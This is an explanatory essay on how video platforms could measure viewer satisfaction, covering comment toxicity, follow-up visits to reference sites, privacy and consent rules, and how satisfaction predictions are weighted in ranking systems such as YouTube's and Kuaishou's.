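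Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021), in *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, compared about 6.5 million Facebook comments on news articles from October 2018 with comments that a representative sample of 2,200 Americans were asked to write on some of the same articles. They used software to estimate what share of readers would find each comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The average estimate was 77% higher for the Facebook comments (0.33) than for the sample's (0.19).

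People who often comment about politics are more interested in it and hold more polarised views than others, which explains part of the gap. But in the survey, frequent commenters wrote only slightly more toxic comments than people who never comment, so the setting probably matters too, including the comments already there. When Kim and colleagues showed people an article's two most popular comments, and those were among the most toxic, the average toxicity of what people wrote rose from 0.21 to 0.33. Civil comments had no significant effect. Later angry comments under a video may therefore be more a response to earlier comments than to the video.

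*Clicks, comments, consequences* (2025) found that positive comments on YouTube were more than twice as common as negative ones. But creators can delete comments, and those surveyed reported removing nine a week on average, so the remaining comments may be more positive than everything people wrote. Creators can also reward comments they like with a "heart", a badge that other viewers can see.

Some comments are paid for or coordinated. A seller of back-pain remedies can pay for grateful testimonials, and an organised group can fill the comments under an exposé with abuse. A language model may classify them all correctly and still mislead the platform about how viewers reacted. Removing duplicates and looking for accounts that act together would catch the cruder attempts.

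Asking for comments is more ordinary, and its effect depends on the question. "Type YES if you agree" raises the comment count but provides almost no information. In the study of videos on developmental delays, some creators asked parents how their children's therapy was going, which is more likely to produce evidence of benefit. The answers would still make the advice look more effective than it was if parents who found it useless had stopped watching the channel.

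## Using later visits to reference sites as evidence

Most viewers never comment on a video, but some of them look things up afterwards. Suppose the man with the sore back watches the physiotherapist's video and hears that numbness can mean pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine. Ten minutes later he opens an encyclopedia article on the condition. He does this unprompted, and reading an article takes more effort than pressing "like". The visit also earns the platform no money, unlike a return to the platform.

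Follow-up browsing is what a viewer looks up or visits after a video. A later visit to a reference site has at least six possible explanations, even though it seems to be good evidence that the video made the viewer think.

| Why he opened the article | What it suggests about the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Curiosity: the video got him interested in how the spine works | Probably good |
| Learning: he wants more detail than the video gave | Probably good |
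| Confusion: the presenter used terms he didn't understand | Relevant to him, but badly explained |
| Doubt: he suspects the presenter is wrong | Depends on who is right |
| Alarm: he thinks he may have the condition | Valuable if he may have it, harmful if he worries for nothing |
| He sees his doctor tomorrow and would have read the article anyway | Nothing |

Doubt is the most awkward of these for a platform. If he had watched the three stretches instead, suspected that the promise was false and read an article that confirmed his suspicion, the article would have kept him from believing the video. A platform that counted the visit in the video's favour would be rewarding the video for making a claim he doubted.

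It is also ambiguous when a viewer doesn't visit a reference site. The video may have answered all her questions, or it may have bored her.

### Visits that the platform prompts

YouTube causes some of these visits itself. According to its help page *Topical context in information panel*, YouTube may show a panel under videos on topics prone to misinformation, such as the moon landing. The panel gives background from an independent source, such as Encyclopedia Britannica or Wikipedia, and links to that source's website. YouTube's *Information panel providing publisher context* describes a different panel, which appears under news videos, explains how the publisher is funded and links to the publisher's Wikipedia page.

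Science Feedback's *Use of information panels on YouTube videos containing misinformation* points out that YouTube shows the same topical panel on a video that promotes a false claim as on a reliable video about the subject. According to the same analysis, YouTube showed such panels over 4 billion times in the EU in the first half of 2023. A visit to Britannica after a video about the moon landing may therefore show only that the viewer noticed the link in the panel.

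YouTube could correct for this by comparing only videos that carry the same panel, or by hiding the panel from a random share of viewers and measuring how much visits fall. Outsiders would find this harder because, according to AI Forensics' *Youtube moderation report*, there is little transparency about which countries and languages have the panels.

A prompt can produce a huge number of visits unrelated to people's interests. The Google Assistant app gave "Show Cleopatra on Wikipedia" as an example command. ScienceAlert's *Cleopatra Wasn't a Hot Topic in 2022* reports that the article had about 2.5 million views a year before the app became widespread, and attributes more than 50 million views in 2022 to the prompt. The Pew Research Center (2026) left Cleopatra out of its list of Wikipedia's most popular pages. It also excluded the articles on YouTube and Facebook, which people probably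 open by accident, any page with less than 5% of its views from mobile devices, and traffic that Wikipedia identifies as automated.

### What one visit is worth

Suppose a platform has somehow established that a visit follows 4% of good recommendations and 2% of bad ones. Before it looks at the browsing data, it thinks a particular recommendation is as likely to be good as bad. (The figures in this example and its variations below are illustrative.) Bayes' rule gives

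P(good | visit) = 0.04 × 0.5 / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 67%,

P(good | no visit) = 0.96 × 0.5 / (0.96 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 49.5%.

A visit doubles the odds that the recommendation was good, from 1:1 to 2:1, though a third of visits follow bad recommendations. Only 3% of recommendations lead to a visit. For the other 97%, the lack of a visit barely changes the odds, because very few viewers visit a reference site whether the recommendation was good or bad.

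Even the 67% may only reflect the type of video. Suppose that 5% of people look something up after a documentary and 1% do after a comedy clip, whether the recommendation was good or bad. If documentaries make up three quarters of the good recommendations and a quarter of the bad ones, and comedy clips make up the rest, the overall rates are 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 1% = 4% after good recommendations and 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2% after bad ones. These are the rates the platform started with, but a visit only indicates that the video was probably a documentary, which the platform already knew. Visits would therefore not help it compare one documentary with another, and using them to compare documentaries with comedy would penalise every comedy clip because viewers have less reason to look something up after comedy.

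Combining data from many viewers deals with the shortage of data. Suppose 10,000 people watch a video about the sweetener aspartame, and the platform observes 300 of them opening an encyclopedia article on aspartame within a day. Without the video, the expected number would have been 100. If people decide independently, chance would typically move that number up or down by about √100, or 10. The excess of 200 is twenty times as large, so the video almost certainly led to more visits.

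The platform still doesn't know why people made the extra visits. The 200 people may have become interested in how sweeteners work, suspected that the presenter was exaggerating, or panicked about what they had been drinking for years. With a million viewers, the platform could estimate the number of extra visits much more precisely, but it still wouldn't know the reasons for them.

The excess is also a net figure. The video may have sent 240 people to the article and answered the questions of 40 others who would otherwise have opened it. A video that explained aspartame well could therefore lead to fewer visits than expected, and the platform would then conclude that it had made people less curious.

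### Finding the baseline

The simplest way to estimate the 100 expected visits is from the article's own past traffic. Fernández‐Bellon and Kane (2019), in *Natural history films raise species awareness*, did this for species in *Planet Earth II*, a BBC wildlife series that drew about 12 million viewers per episode. The six episodes, broadcast in November and December 2016, mentioned 113 animal species. The researchers collected the daily views of each species' Wikipedia page for 2016 and used software to identify unusual peaks, up to three per page.

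For 41% of the species, page views had a peak on the day of the broadcast or the day after, significantly more often than for a control group of species from the original *Planet Earth* series. Fernández‐Bellon and Kane measured each jump by subtracting the page's median daily views over the twelve months to June 2016. The jumps tended to be larger for species that were on screen longer. They were comparable to the extra views that pages get on "world species days", campaigns designed to draw attention to an animal.

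The effect often lasted. The researchers could follow 43 of the species whose page views had peaked, and used related pages to predict how many views each would have had if the series had never aired. Six months later, 44% were still getting significantly more views than predicted. This matters because a brief spike could just be people checking a name during the programme.

The page-visit counts are good evidence that a film can lead people to look up a species in an encyclopedia, even a locust or a railroad worm. But the counts are totals for each page, so they don't show whether a particular visitor had seen the programme or what they thought of it. Donations to two wildlife charities showed no clear link with the broadcasts. That doesn't prove the interest was shallow, since viewers may have donated much later or to one of many other charities.

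The study also shows that someone has to decide which page belongs to which video. The narration called the loggerhead shrike a "butcherbird", and visits rose sharply on the butcherbird page, which covers a different group of birds. The shrike's own page had no peak. University College Cork's *Do nature documentaries make a difference* reports that the racer snakes that chased young iguanas in the series' most famous scene had no Wikipedia page until two days after the broadcast. A platform that looked only for visits to each animal's own page would have concluded that neither animal had interested anyone.

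A television series suits this method because millions of people watch it on the same evening. An online video usually gets its views over months, while other events also affect what people look up. If a newspaper reports a new study of aspartame, more people will watch a video about aspartame and more will open the reference article on it, even if nobody goes from one to the other.

A platform with data on individuals can do better, for example by comparing each viewer with a similar person who didn't watch, matched on age, country, past viewing and recent searches. It should also match on the day and hour, because people look things up for different reasons at different times. But the recommender showed the video to these viewers because it predicted they would be interested. A woman who has just learned that she has diabetes is more likely to watch a video about sweeteners, and more likely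 to read about them whether or not she watches it. Unless the platform has data on her diagnosis, it will match her with someone who has no such reason to read about sweeteners, and wrongly attribute her visit to the video.

Randomly varying the recommendations avoids this. Suppose the system selects 200,000 people as candidates for the video, recommends it to a random half, and shows the others the next item on their lists. In the first half, 10,000 people watch the video. The platform then counts visits to the article by everyone in each half, including people who ignored the recommendation.

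| | Recommended | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Watched the video | 10,000 | 0 |
| Opened the article within a day | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The excess is again 200, or 2 for every 100 people who watched. Chance would typically produce a difference of about √(1,200 + 1,000), or 47, so the result is still clear. It is less clear than before because the 90,000 people who never watched add noise. The calculation also assumes that the title and thumbnail don't lead people to the article if they don't watch the video, but a title such as "Your diet drink is poisoning you" might well lead some of them there.

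The platform also has to decide how long to keep counting visits. A one-hour limit includes someone who pauses to check a fact but misses someone who reads about sweeteners before her next trip to the supermarket. A longer period includes more visits that have nothing to do with the video. If 100 of the 10,000 viewers would open the article on any given day anyway, the expected total over thirty days is 3,000 visits, with chance variation of about 55. The 200 extra visits would be less than four times the chance variation, compared with twenty times over one day. If the video led another 20 people to open the article in the third week, the platform couldn't detect them, though they may be the people it affected most.

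### Why people open Wikipedia

None of these methods explains why people visit. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (Singer, Lemmerich and colleagues, 2017) reports a short survey that asked readers of English Wikipedia why they were reading the article in front of them. Some readers saw an invitation to the survey during eight days in March 2016, and the 29,372 people who took part could give more than one reason.

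| Reason for reading the article | Share of readers |
|---|---|
| Something in the media mentioned the topic | 30% |
| The topic matters to them and they want to learn more | 25% |
| It came up in a conversation | 22% |
| Boredom, or exploring at random | 20% |
| Work or school | 16% |
| A current event | 13% |
| A personal decision, such as where to travel | 10% |

Media were the most common reason for visiting, which supports the idea that a video can lead to a visit. Of the people who gave this reason, 58% were new to the topic, compared with 47% of all readers, so the media do seem to bring people to unfamiliar subjects. But only 19% of this group wanted an in-depth understanding, while the rest mostly wanted an overview or a single fact.

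The survey didn't distinguish curiosity from doubt, because someone who loved a film and someone who thought it was dishonest would both answer that a piece of media had mentioned the topic. It also didn't include a question about whether the article had helped.

Singer and colleagues then linked the answers to Wikipedia's server logs and found that behaviour is only a weak guide to people's reasons for visiting. Bored readers tended to follow links from one article to another, read quickly and jump between topics. Yet even among readers who had arrived from another Wikipedia page, only 29% said they were bored, compared with 19.5% overall. Readers of mathematics articles were more than twice as likely as average to be working or studying, but only 35% of them were. A platform that inferred the reason for a visit from browsing patterns alone would usually be guessing.

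*Why the World Reads Wikipedia* (2018) repeated the survey in 14 languages and found that people's reasons for reading differ substantially between them. Only some of the links between reasons and behaviour were similar across languages. A platform that established what visits mean for viewers in Britain therefore couldn't assume they mean the same in Japan.

### Whether people learn from what they look up

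Even a viewer who opens an article to learn may not learn much. Yu, Gadiraju and colleagues (2018) tested this with web searches in *Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions*. They recruited people online, gave each a quiz on one of 11 topics, such as tornadoes or HIV, let them search the web for as long as they liked, and then repeated the quiz. The 468 people included in the analysis spent about five minutes searching and opened five or six pages on average.

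Average scores rose from 41% to 59%, and about 70% of participants improved. The researchers recorded everything participants did on the search site and checked which behaviours went with a larger improvement. A correlation of 1 would mean that a behaviour and improvement rise together exactly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

| Behaviour | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Longest active time on a single page | 0.31 |
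| Average active time per page | 0.29 |
| Total active time on pages | 0.24 |
| Number of different pages opened | 0.03 |
| Length of the whole session | −0.02 |

People who opened more pages didn't learn more, so a platform can't judge learning by counting visits alone. Time spent reading is more informative, but even the best measure accounts for only about 9% of the differences in improvement. Yu, Gadiraju and colleagues combined dozens of behaviours in a model that sorted people into low, moderate and high improvement. It was right 47.5% of the time, compared with 38% for always guessing "moderate". The 47.5% comes from the best of many versions of the model, so it is probably slightly too high.

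The quizzes may overstate how much people learned. Every question was true or false, with "I don't know" as a third option that counted as wrong. In the first quiz, the researchers discouraged guessing and the score didn't affect anyone's pay. In the second, a high score could earn a bonus. Someone who answered "I don't know" to four out of ten questions the first time and guessed them all the second time would gain 20 percentage points on average without learning anything. A comparison group that took both quizzes without searching would have shown how much of the improvement came from guessing.

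People also improved less on topics they already knew. On HIV they started at 66% and gained 5 points, while on Orcas Island, a less familiar topic, they started at 35% and gained 31. Ten minutes on the same article could therefore teach one viewer much more than another. These people also had a task, a quiz and the chance to earn a bonus. Someone browsing after a documentary has none of these, so the link between reading time and learning may be weaker for them.

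Search engines have had to interpret this sort of behaviour for much longer than video platforms. In *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, Fox, Karnawat and colleagues found that searchers' behaviour correlated with how satisfied they said they were, and that the best predictions of satisfaction with a page combined clicks, time spent and how the person left. What someone does after reading a page can therefore be as useful a signal as her opening it. If she returns at once to the search results and tries a different link, the first page probably didn't help her.

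A video platform can borrow the idea, but later visits are harder to interpret. A search begins with a question, so a good result is one that answers it. If a viewer visits an encyclopedia after a video and leaves satisfied, that shows the encyclopedia answered their question, but the video may have either prompted the question or failed to answer it.

### Checking visits against surveys and quizzes

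To learn how well visits indicate benefit on its own site, a platform would have to calibrate them against a better measure of benefit for a small number of people. It could ask people who opened the aspartame article why they did so. But a third of them would have opened it anyway, so the platform would also have to ask visitors in a comparison group and subtract their count for each answer.

Suppose the platform does this, with 10,000 viewers and 10,000 comparable people who didn't see the video, and every visitor gives one main reason. (These figures are also illustrative.)

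| Main reason for visiting | With the video | Without it | Extra visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious, or wanted to learn | 120 | 70 | 50 |
| Doubted something they had heard | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Worried about their health | 75 | 5 | 70 |
| Other | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 200 |

Curiosity is the most common reason for visiting among the video's viewers, but it accounts for only a quarter of the extra visits the video caused. Most of those extra visits came from doubt and worry. Whether they were good or bad depends on whether the video was accurate, which a survey of visitors can't show.

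A short quiz about aspartame would help with that. The platform could give it a week later to random members of both groups, whether or not they had visited the article. If the people who saw the video know more than the others, the video taught them something, directly or by sending them to the article. If they are more confident but wrong more often, it misled them. The platform could then check whether videos that lead to many extra visits are usually the ones that improve quiz scores. It would have to repeat the comparison for documentaries, comedy, health advice and other kinds of video, because people look things up more often after some kinds than others.

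Singer and colleagues' survey of Wikipedia readers is a good model for part of this. They weighted the answers to correct for response bias, and could use the logs to see what people who ignored the survey had read. The weighting changed the results only slightly, but it couldn't account for someone too alarmed by an article to answer.

Researchers could in turn use visits to check what people say in surveys. Islambouli, Ingram and colleagues, in *Using Video Streaming Feeds to Encourage Informal Learning*, gave students a video app for a week and mixed short educational clips into some of their feeds. The analysis covers 37 students. Those who had seen the clips averaged 4.1 on a five-point scale when asked if they planned to spend more time watching informative videos, and the others averaged 2.3. But the clips may have made it obvious which answer the researchers hoped for, and the study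 ended before anyone could check whether the students kept to their plans. A record of what they looked up in the following month would have been better evidence than their intentions.

### Who could collect the data

No video platform is publicly known to rank videos by whether viewers later visit reference sites. YouTube's published account of its recommender doesn't list such visits among its signals. A company might use a viewer's searches to guess her interests, and show her more videos about moles after she looks them up. That would treat the lookup as evidence of her interests rather than of whether the earlier video did her any good.

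A platform can easily see clicks on its own links, including those in information panels, but it can't normally see where people go after they leave. Google is unusual because it owns the largest search engine and the most popular browser as well as YouTube. Its search logs can show that someone searched for "aspartame" after a video and clicked on an encyclopedia article, and a browser that saves people's history to their accounts can record visits that didn't start with a search. A company that runs only a video app would have to get such data from someone else.

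Wikipedia publishes view counts for each article, and Fernández‐Bellon and Kane needed only these. But as the Wikimedia Foundation's *Social media traffic report pilot* notes, the counts cover total traffic, so they don't show where readers came from. They are useful for a television series with 12 million viewers, whereas 200 extra visits from a video with 10,000 viewers would be indistinguishable from ordinary changes in a popular article's traffic.

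Visits to encyclopedias are also becoming a poorer record of what people look up. *AI Search and Social Video Have Impact on Wikipedia Traffic* (ETCentric, October 2025) reported that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8%. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, attributed the fall to AI summaries that answer people's questions directly and to younger people increasingly finding information in videos. Someone who wonders about aspartame may ask a chatbot and never open an article. A platform that compared this year's visits with last year's would wrongly conclude that its recommendations had become less interesting. It could also try to count questions to chatbots, but those are often much more personal than page views.

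### Consent and the law in Europe

In the European Union, some companies need the user's consent to connect these records, even if they already hold them all. Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", the very large technology companies that the European Commission has designated under the law. Without consent, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its core services with personal data from its other services or from other companies, or use personal data from a core service in a separate service. The Commission lists YouTube, Google Search and Chrome as distinct core services of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the rule has covered the connection this method needs since it began to apply to Alphabet in March 2024.

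The company has to offer a specific choice, and if someone refuses, it can't ask again for the same purpose more than once a year. Google now lets people in the EU choose which of its services to link. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because it found that the company hadn't offered Facebook and Instagram users a proper alternative to combining their data for advertising.

Consent also affects the quality of the evidence. People who agree to link their services probably differ from people who refuse. They may worry less about being watched, and someone who looks up embarrassing symptoms has an especially strong reason to refuse. The platform would therefore face the same response bias as in surveys.

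### Measuring without keeping a record

A company could learn how many viewers opened an article related to a video without learning which ones did. Each viewer's browser would check on her own device and send back only "yes" or "no". To protect her further, the browser could use a method called randomised response, which makes some answers random. The browser tosses a virtual coin and reports the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the browser tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever she did. A single "yes" then doesn't prove that she opened the article, but the company can still estimate the total because it knows the probability of a random answer.

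This makes differences between groups hard to detect when visits are rare. Of 10,000 viewers, about 2,500 will report "yes" because of the second coin alone. If 300 really visited, the expected total is 2,500 + 150 = 2,650, and if 100 did, it is 2,550. Chance would typically change the difference between two such groups by about 62, so the company couldn't reliably distinguish between them, even though the excess of 200 visits was unmistakable in the raw data. With a million people in each group and the same visit rates, the expected difference is 10,000 and chance would typically change it by only about 620, so the method works well for the most popular videos and badly for most others.

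Adding random noise to the total instead of to each person's answer requires far less noise. The total would typically be off by only one or two visits for the same formal level of protection. But viewers would have to trust whoever adds up the true answers, or the cryptography that hides them.

Neither technique removes the need for consent. The browser still has to examine what the viewer reads, and EU law generally requires permission to use information stored on someone's device for a purpose they didn't ask for. Some people will object to this even if no record leaves their phone.

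### Whether the gain is worth the surveillance

Unlike a rating given as the video ends, follow-up browsing can reveal effects that viewers wouldn't report, including interest that lasts for months. It also doesn't depend on viewers being willing to fill in a form.

However, a visit is weak evidence about any one viewer, and most viewers never make one. The platform can't interpret the visits without surveys or quizzes, which could measure satisfaction and learning more directly. If creators knew that visits counted, they could also tell viewers to open an article.

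Using visits in everyday ranking would require some of the most sensitive records a company can hold. What people look up after a video can reveal an illness, a pregnancy, religious doubts or a plan to leave a partner, often before they have told anyone. Combining these records with viewing history would also show what led people to look. If people knew that opening an article would change their recommendations, some would stop looking things up, which would harm them more than a slightly worse ranking would.

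It is hard to justify collecting all this data from everyone for such weak evidence. A platform could instead recruit several thousand people who agree to share their browsing for a month, let them delete anything they like, and pay them to answer a few questions about what they watched and read. If, for illustration, 5,000 people each watched 20 videos a day and looked something up after 3% of them, the platform would have about 3,000 visits a day to study. That is far too few to judge individual videos, but enough to find out whether visits after health videos usually come from curiosity or from fear.

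## Putting the estimate into the ranking

Once a platform can predict how likely a viewer is to be satisfied with a video, its designers have to decide how much that prediction should affect the ranking. As an illustration, suppose a recommender predicts that a viewer will watch video A for 8 minutes, with a 30% chance of being satisfied, and video B for 4 minutes, with an 80% chance. Which video ranks higher depends on how the designers combine predicted watch time and predicted satisfaction.

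| Ranking rule | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes alone | 8 | 4 | A |
| Minutes × chance of satisfaction | 2.4 | 3.2 | B |
| Minutes + 10 × chance of satisfaction | 11 | 12 | B |
| Minutes + 6 × chance of satisfaction | 9.8 | 8.8 | A |
| Minutes, but only if the chance is at least 50% | Excluded | 4 | B |
| Minutes, but only if the chance is at least 25% | 8 | 4 | A |
| Chance of satisfaction alone | 0.3 | 0.8 | B |

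### Multiplying or adding

Multiplying the estimate by the predicted watch time gives a prediction of what *On YouTube's recommendation system* calls valued watchtime, the number of minutes the viewer would consider well spent. The result is easy to interpret, and the designers don't seem to need a weight to combine the two quantities.

They can still weaken the effect of satisfaction. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, mention raising a signal to a power before combining it with others. The score is then

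minutes × (chance of satisfaction)^α,

where α = 1 gives the plain product and α = 0 gives watch time alone. A has twice as many minutes as B, so B wins only while (0.8/0.3)^α is greater than 2. Once α falls below about 0.71, A comes first again.

The product is also exact only if satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for equally long. Suppose the 30% who like A watch for 15 minutes and the rest for 5, which still averages 8. The 80% who like B watch for 4.5 minutes and the rest for 2, which averages 4. A then produces 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 valued minutes and B only 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6, yet the plain product ranks B first. A platform can avoid this error by training a model to predict valued minutes directly.

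Multiplying also keeps a preference for long viewing. For the man with the sore back, the products are 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 for the three stretches and 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 for the physiotherapist, so the stretches rank higher.

Adding can correct for that, because a high enough weight lets a short, satisfying video rank above a much longer one. Other signals are also easy to add to the sum. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes leaked documents that describe such a sum at TikTok, with separate weights for the chance of a like, the chance of a comment, the expected playing time and the chance that the video plays at all.

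For A and B, the sum puts B first only if the weight *w* satisfies

4 + 0.8w > 8 + 0.3w,

which means that *w* must be above 8. The weight works as a price. Choosing B gives up 4 minutes of viewing for half a satisfied viewer on average, so a platform that chooses B is willing to pay at least 8 minutes for each extra satisfied viewer.

When the terms are added, a fixed weight on satisfaction has less influence on the ranking of longer videos. With a weight of 10, B scores 12 and A scores 11. If the viewer would watch each video for twice as long, A scores 19 and B scores 16, although the chances of satisfaction haven't changed. Multiplying watch time by the chance of satisfaction would still put B first. A platform that adds the terms may therefore need different weights for short clips and films.

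### Setting a floor

A floor prevents long watch time from making up for a low chance of satisfaction. This suits cases where the designers consider some results unacceptable, but the cut-off is abrupt. A floor of 50% would exclude a documentary with a 49% chance and admit a dull clip with a 51% chance. If the admitted videos are then ranked by watch time, further differences in satisfaction don't affect their order.

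The designers could instead set a floor for the average over all recommendations. Suppose they require average satisfaction of 60% and otherwise maximise watch time, and every viewer faces the same choice between A and B. The system can then show A to 40% of viewers and B to the rest, because 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60%. This meets the target with average viewing of 5.6 minutes, but 40% of viewers still get a video that will probably disappoint them.

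Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system of this kind at YouTube. It looks for the ranking policy π that solves

maximise J₁(π), subject to Jₖ(π) ≥ βₖ for every other objective *k*,

where each *J* is a total of present and future rewards and each β is a floor. J₁ is based on viewers' satisfaction with what they watch. The paper doesn't name the other objectives. If watch time is one of them, its floor limits how much viewing the system can give up to satisfy people.

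Other video platforms have made watch time the main objective. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) treats it as a main goal because every view produces some watch time and companies compete for users' attention. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023) describes a related method, now in use on a popular platform, which maximises one response while keeping others in balance. The choice of main objective matters because the system keeps improving it but only has to keep the others at or above their floors.

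A floor can also make the ranking more predictable when engineers change the system. Wu and colleagues first combined their objectives with fixed weights, but often had to search for new ones after changing the model, because a weight that suits one model's predictions may be too high or too low for another's. They therefore made the system recalculate the weights during training. It tests its scores on videos it has promoted at random and searches for the smallest adjustment that keeps the scores sufficiently correlated with each secondary objective. The same model change moved one secondary objective by 13.15% under fixed weights and by 1.46% under the new method.

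### Training the ranker on satisfaction

The remaining option is to train the recommender to increase satisfaction. Designers then don't have to guess a formula, and the system can learn, for instance, that a like is a stronger sign of satisfaction for one kind of video than for another.

Ranking videos by the predicted chance of satisfaction alone would cause a different problem, because the prediction usually applies to people who watch the video. Suppose 1% of the people offered a lecture click on it, and 95% of those who watch are satisfied. Recommending it to 100 people satisfies about one of them. If 20% click on another video and 60% of those are satisfied, recommending it to 100 people satisfies 12.

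YouTube's Learned Ranking Function takes clicks into account. It is a small neural network that receives the main model's predictions and orders videos by

c / (c + a) × L.

Here *c* is the chance that the viewer clicks on a video when she looks at it, and *a* is the chance that she gives up on the list at that point. *L* is how much more reward is expected if she clicks than if she leaves the list. Leaving can have value because someone who ignores the "Up Next" panel may find a better video on the homepage. When Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving to zero, the panel's contribution to YouTube's satisfaction measure rose by 0.2%, but the total for the platform fell by 0.46%.

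The first version of the system raised that measure by 0.21% over the formula it replaced, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. Allowing for people who give up on the list added another 0.66%. These gains are small, but an automated search had already tuned the earlier formula's settings.

Christakopoulou and colleagues apply the same idea to candidate selection at Google. Their program learns from a reward that either adds engagement and predicted satisfaction or multiplies them. In live tests it increased satisfying experiences and reduced unsatisfying ones. It also raised likes, although it wasn't trained to increase them. Candidate selection matters because it comes before ranking, and ranking can't promote a video that wasn't selected, however much weight it gives to satisfaction. Meta similarly uses its survey model in both candidate selection and ranking for Facebook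 Reels.

### How Kuaishou trains on very few answers

Training directly on survey answers is difficult when fewer than one view in 10,000 has one. A neural network learns by slightly adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) after each batch of examples. If behavioural data and survey answers adjust the same parameters, the survey answers will have little effect because there is so much more behavioural data.

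Li and colleagues published Kuaishou's solution, EASQ, which gives the survey answers their own parameters, in January 2026. Kuaishou's main ranker turns information about the viewer and the video into an internal summary, *h*. EASQ adds a small module that learns a correction, *g*, to this summary from survey answers. The module uses LoRA, which builds a large table of adjustments from two much smaller ones. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 table has a million entries, but two 1,000 by 8 tables have only 16,000 in total, so a few answers can have a noticeable effect.

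The next step is to block gradients, the values used to update each parameter during training. The main ranker and a second network, which predicts survey answers, both receive *h* + *g*. The ranker's errors can't alter the module that produces *g*, and the second network's errors can't alter the part that produces *h*, so each side can use what the other has learned without overwriting it.

Both sides learn from pairs of videos. The satisfaction network compares a video that got a better survey answer with one that got a worse answer, and learns to score the better one higher. EASQ then uses the pair to move the main ranker in the same direction. It does so with a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that developers use to train language models on people's choices. The main ranker tries to reduce

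−ln σ(0.1 × (m − r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here *m* is the logarithm of the ratio between the main ranker's scores for the better and the worse video, and *r* is the same quantity for the satisfaction network. If the main ranker scores the videos equally while the satisfaction network scores the better one twice as high, the loss is about 0.73. It falls to 0.69 if the main ranker also scores the better one twice as high, and keeps falling as the main ranker's ratio increases. Every pair therefore trains the main ranker to raise its score for the video with the better answer relative to the other, and the effect is slightly stronger when *m* is smaller than *r*.

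Kuaishou uses only the main ranker's score to order videos for viewers. There is no visible weight on satisfaction in the result, but the designers still choose one during training, when they minimise

L = L_behaviour + λ₁ · L_survey + λ₂ · L_preference.

The last term is the loss that updates the main ranker, so λ₂ sets how strongly survey answers influence it. Increasing λ₂ improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse. Li and colleagues measured ranking quality on pairs from the surveys, so the decline wasn't simply a loss of watch time. The ranker seems to need the behavioural data to predict satisfaction well.

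On past data from two parts of the platform, EASQ ranked a video with a favourable answer first 47.7% and 51.1% of the time, compared with 46.9% and 48.1% for the best competing method. Kuaishou then tested EASQ against the existing system in a seven-day A/B test on 5.1% of traffic.

| Measure | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
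| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Videos forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |

The improvements are small but consistent, and it is encouraging that so few answers could affect the ranking at all. Li and colleagues call the improvements statistically significant but give no confidence intervals. They also interpret the rise in watch time as a sign of lasting value, which a week of data can't establish.

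Because satisfaction and watch time rose together, the test doesn't show what EASQ does when they conflict. All of the gain could have come from replacing videos that people neither watched for long nor liked, a change almost any ranking rule would favour. In a choice like the one between A and B, the behavioural loss would favour A if it rewards longer viewing, the survey loss would favour B, and the result would depend on λ₂. Kuaishou could have tested this by counting how often the old and new rankers chose the more satisfying video when the other had the longer expected viewing time. Meta's test of its survey model leaves the same question open because high ratings and engagement both rose.

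### Who chooses the weights

Milli and colleagues report that employees usually choose the weights, using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranking system with several competing objectives. People tuned the weights on its predictions by hand, according to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019). The later Learned Ranking Function automates more of the work, but its designers still use live experiments to tune the settings that balance its objectives.

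Milli and colleagues also offer a rule for choosing weights. In their model, a system ranks two items for one viewer, who would value one more than the other on reflection. A behaviour is "value-faithful" if she is much more likely to show it towards the better item. If prediction errors for different behaviours are independent, the best weight on each is proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error.

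Suppose, for illustration, that long viewing has a faithfulness of 0.1 and an error variance of 0.01, while a high survey rating has 0.3 and 0.06. The ratios of faithfulness to error variance are 10 and 5, so the survey prediction should get half the weight of long viewing, although it is three times as faithful. If more survey answers reduced the survey prediction's error variance to 0.02, its ratio would rise to 15 and it should get the larger weight.

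Predictions of survey answers can be quite noisy. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven major platforms. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers people gave. If half of all answers are favourable and the predictions are right on average, a correlation of 0.2 means the predictions typically differ from 50% by only about 10 percentage points. Predictions as far apart as 30% and 80% would then be very rare, so even a platform that multiplied watch time by predicted satisfaction would mostly be ranking by watch time.

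A company can't use the rule to find out what its viewers value, because the rule already requires a measure of faithfulness. In practice, the people who set the weights get their definition of success from elsewhere in the company. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objectives. The company has overall goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users. Teams have goals for the next six to twelve months, which they check against a group of users who don't get the new features. A proposed change has to do well in an experiment that usually lasts one or two weeks. The predictions in the ranking formula are the lowest level.

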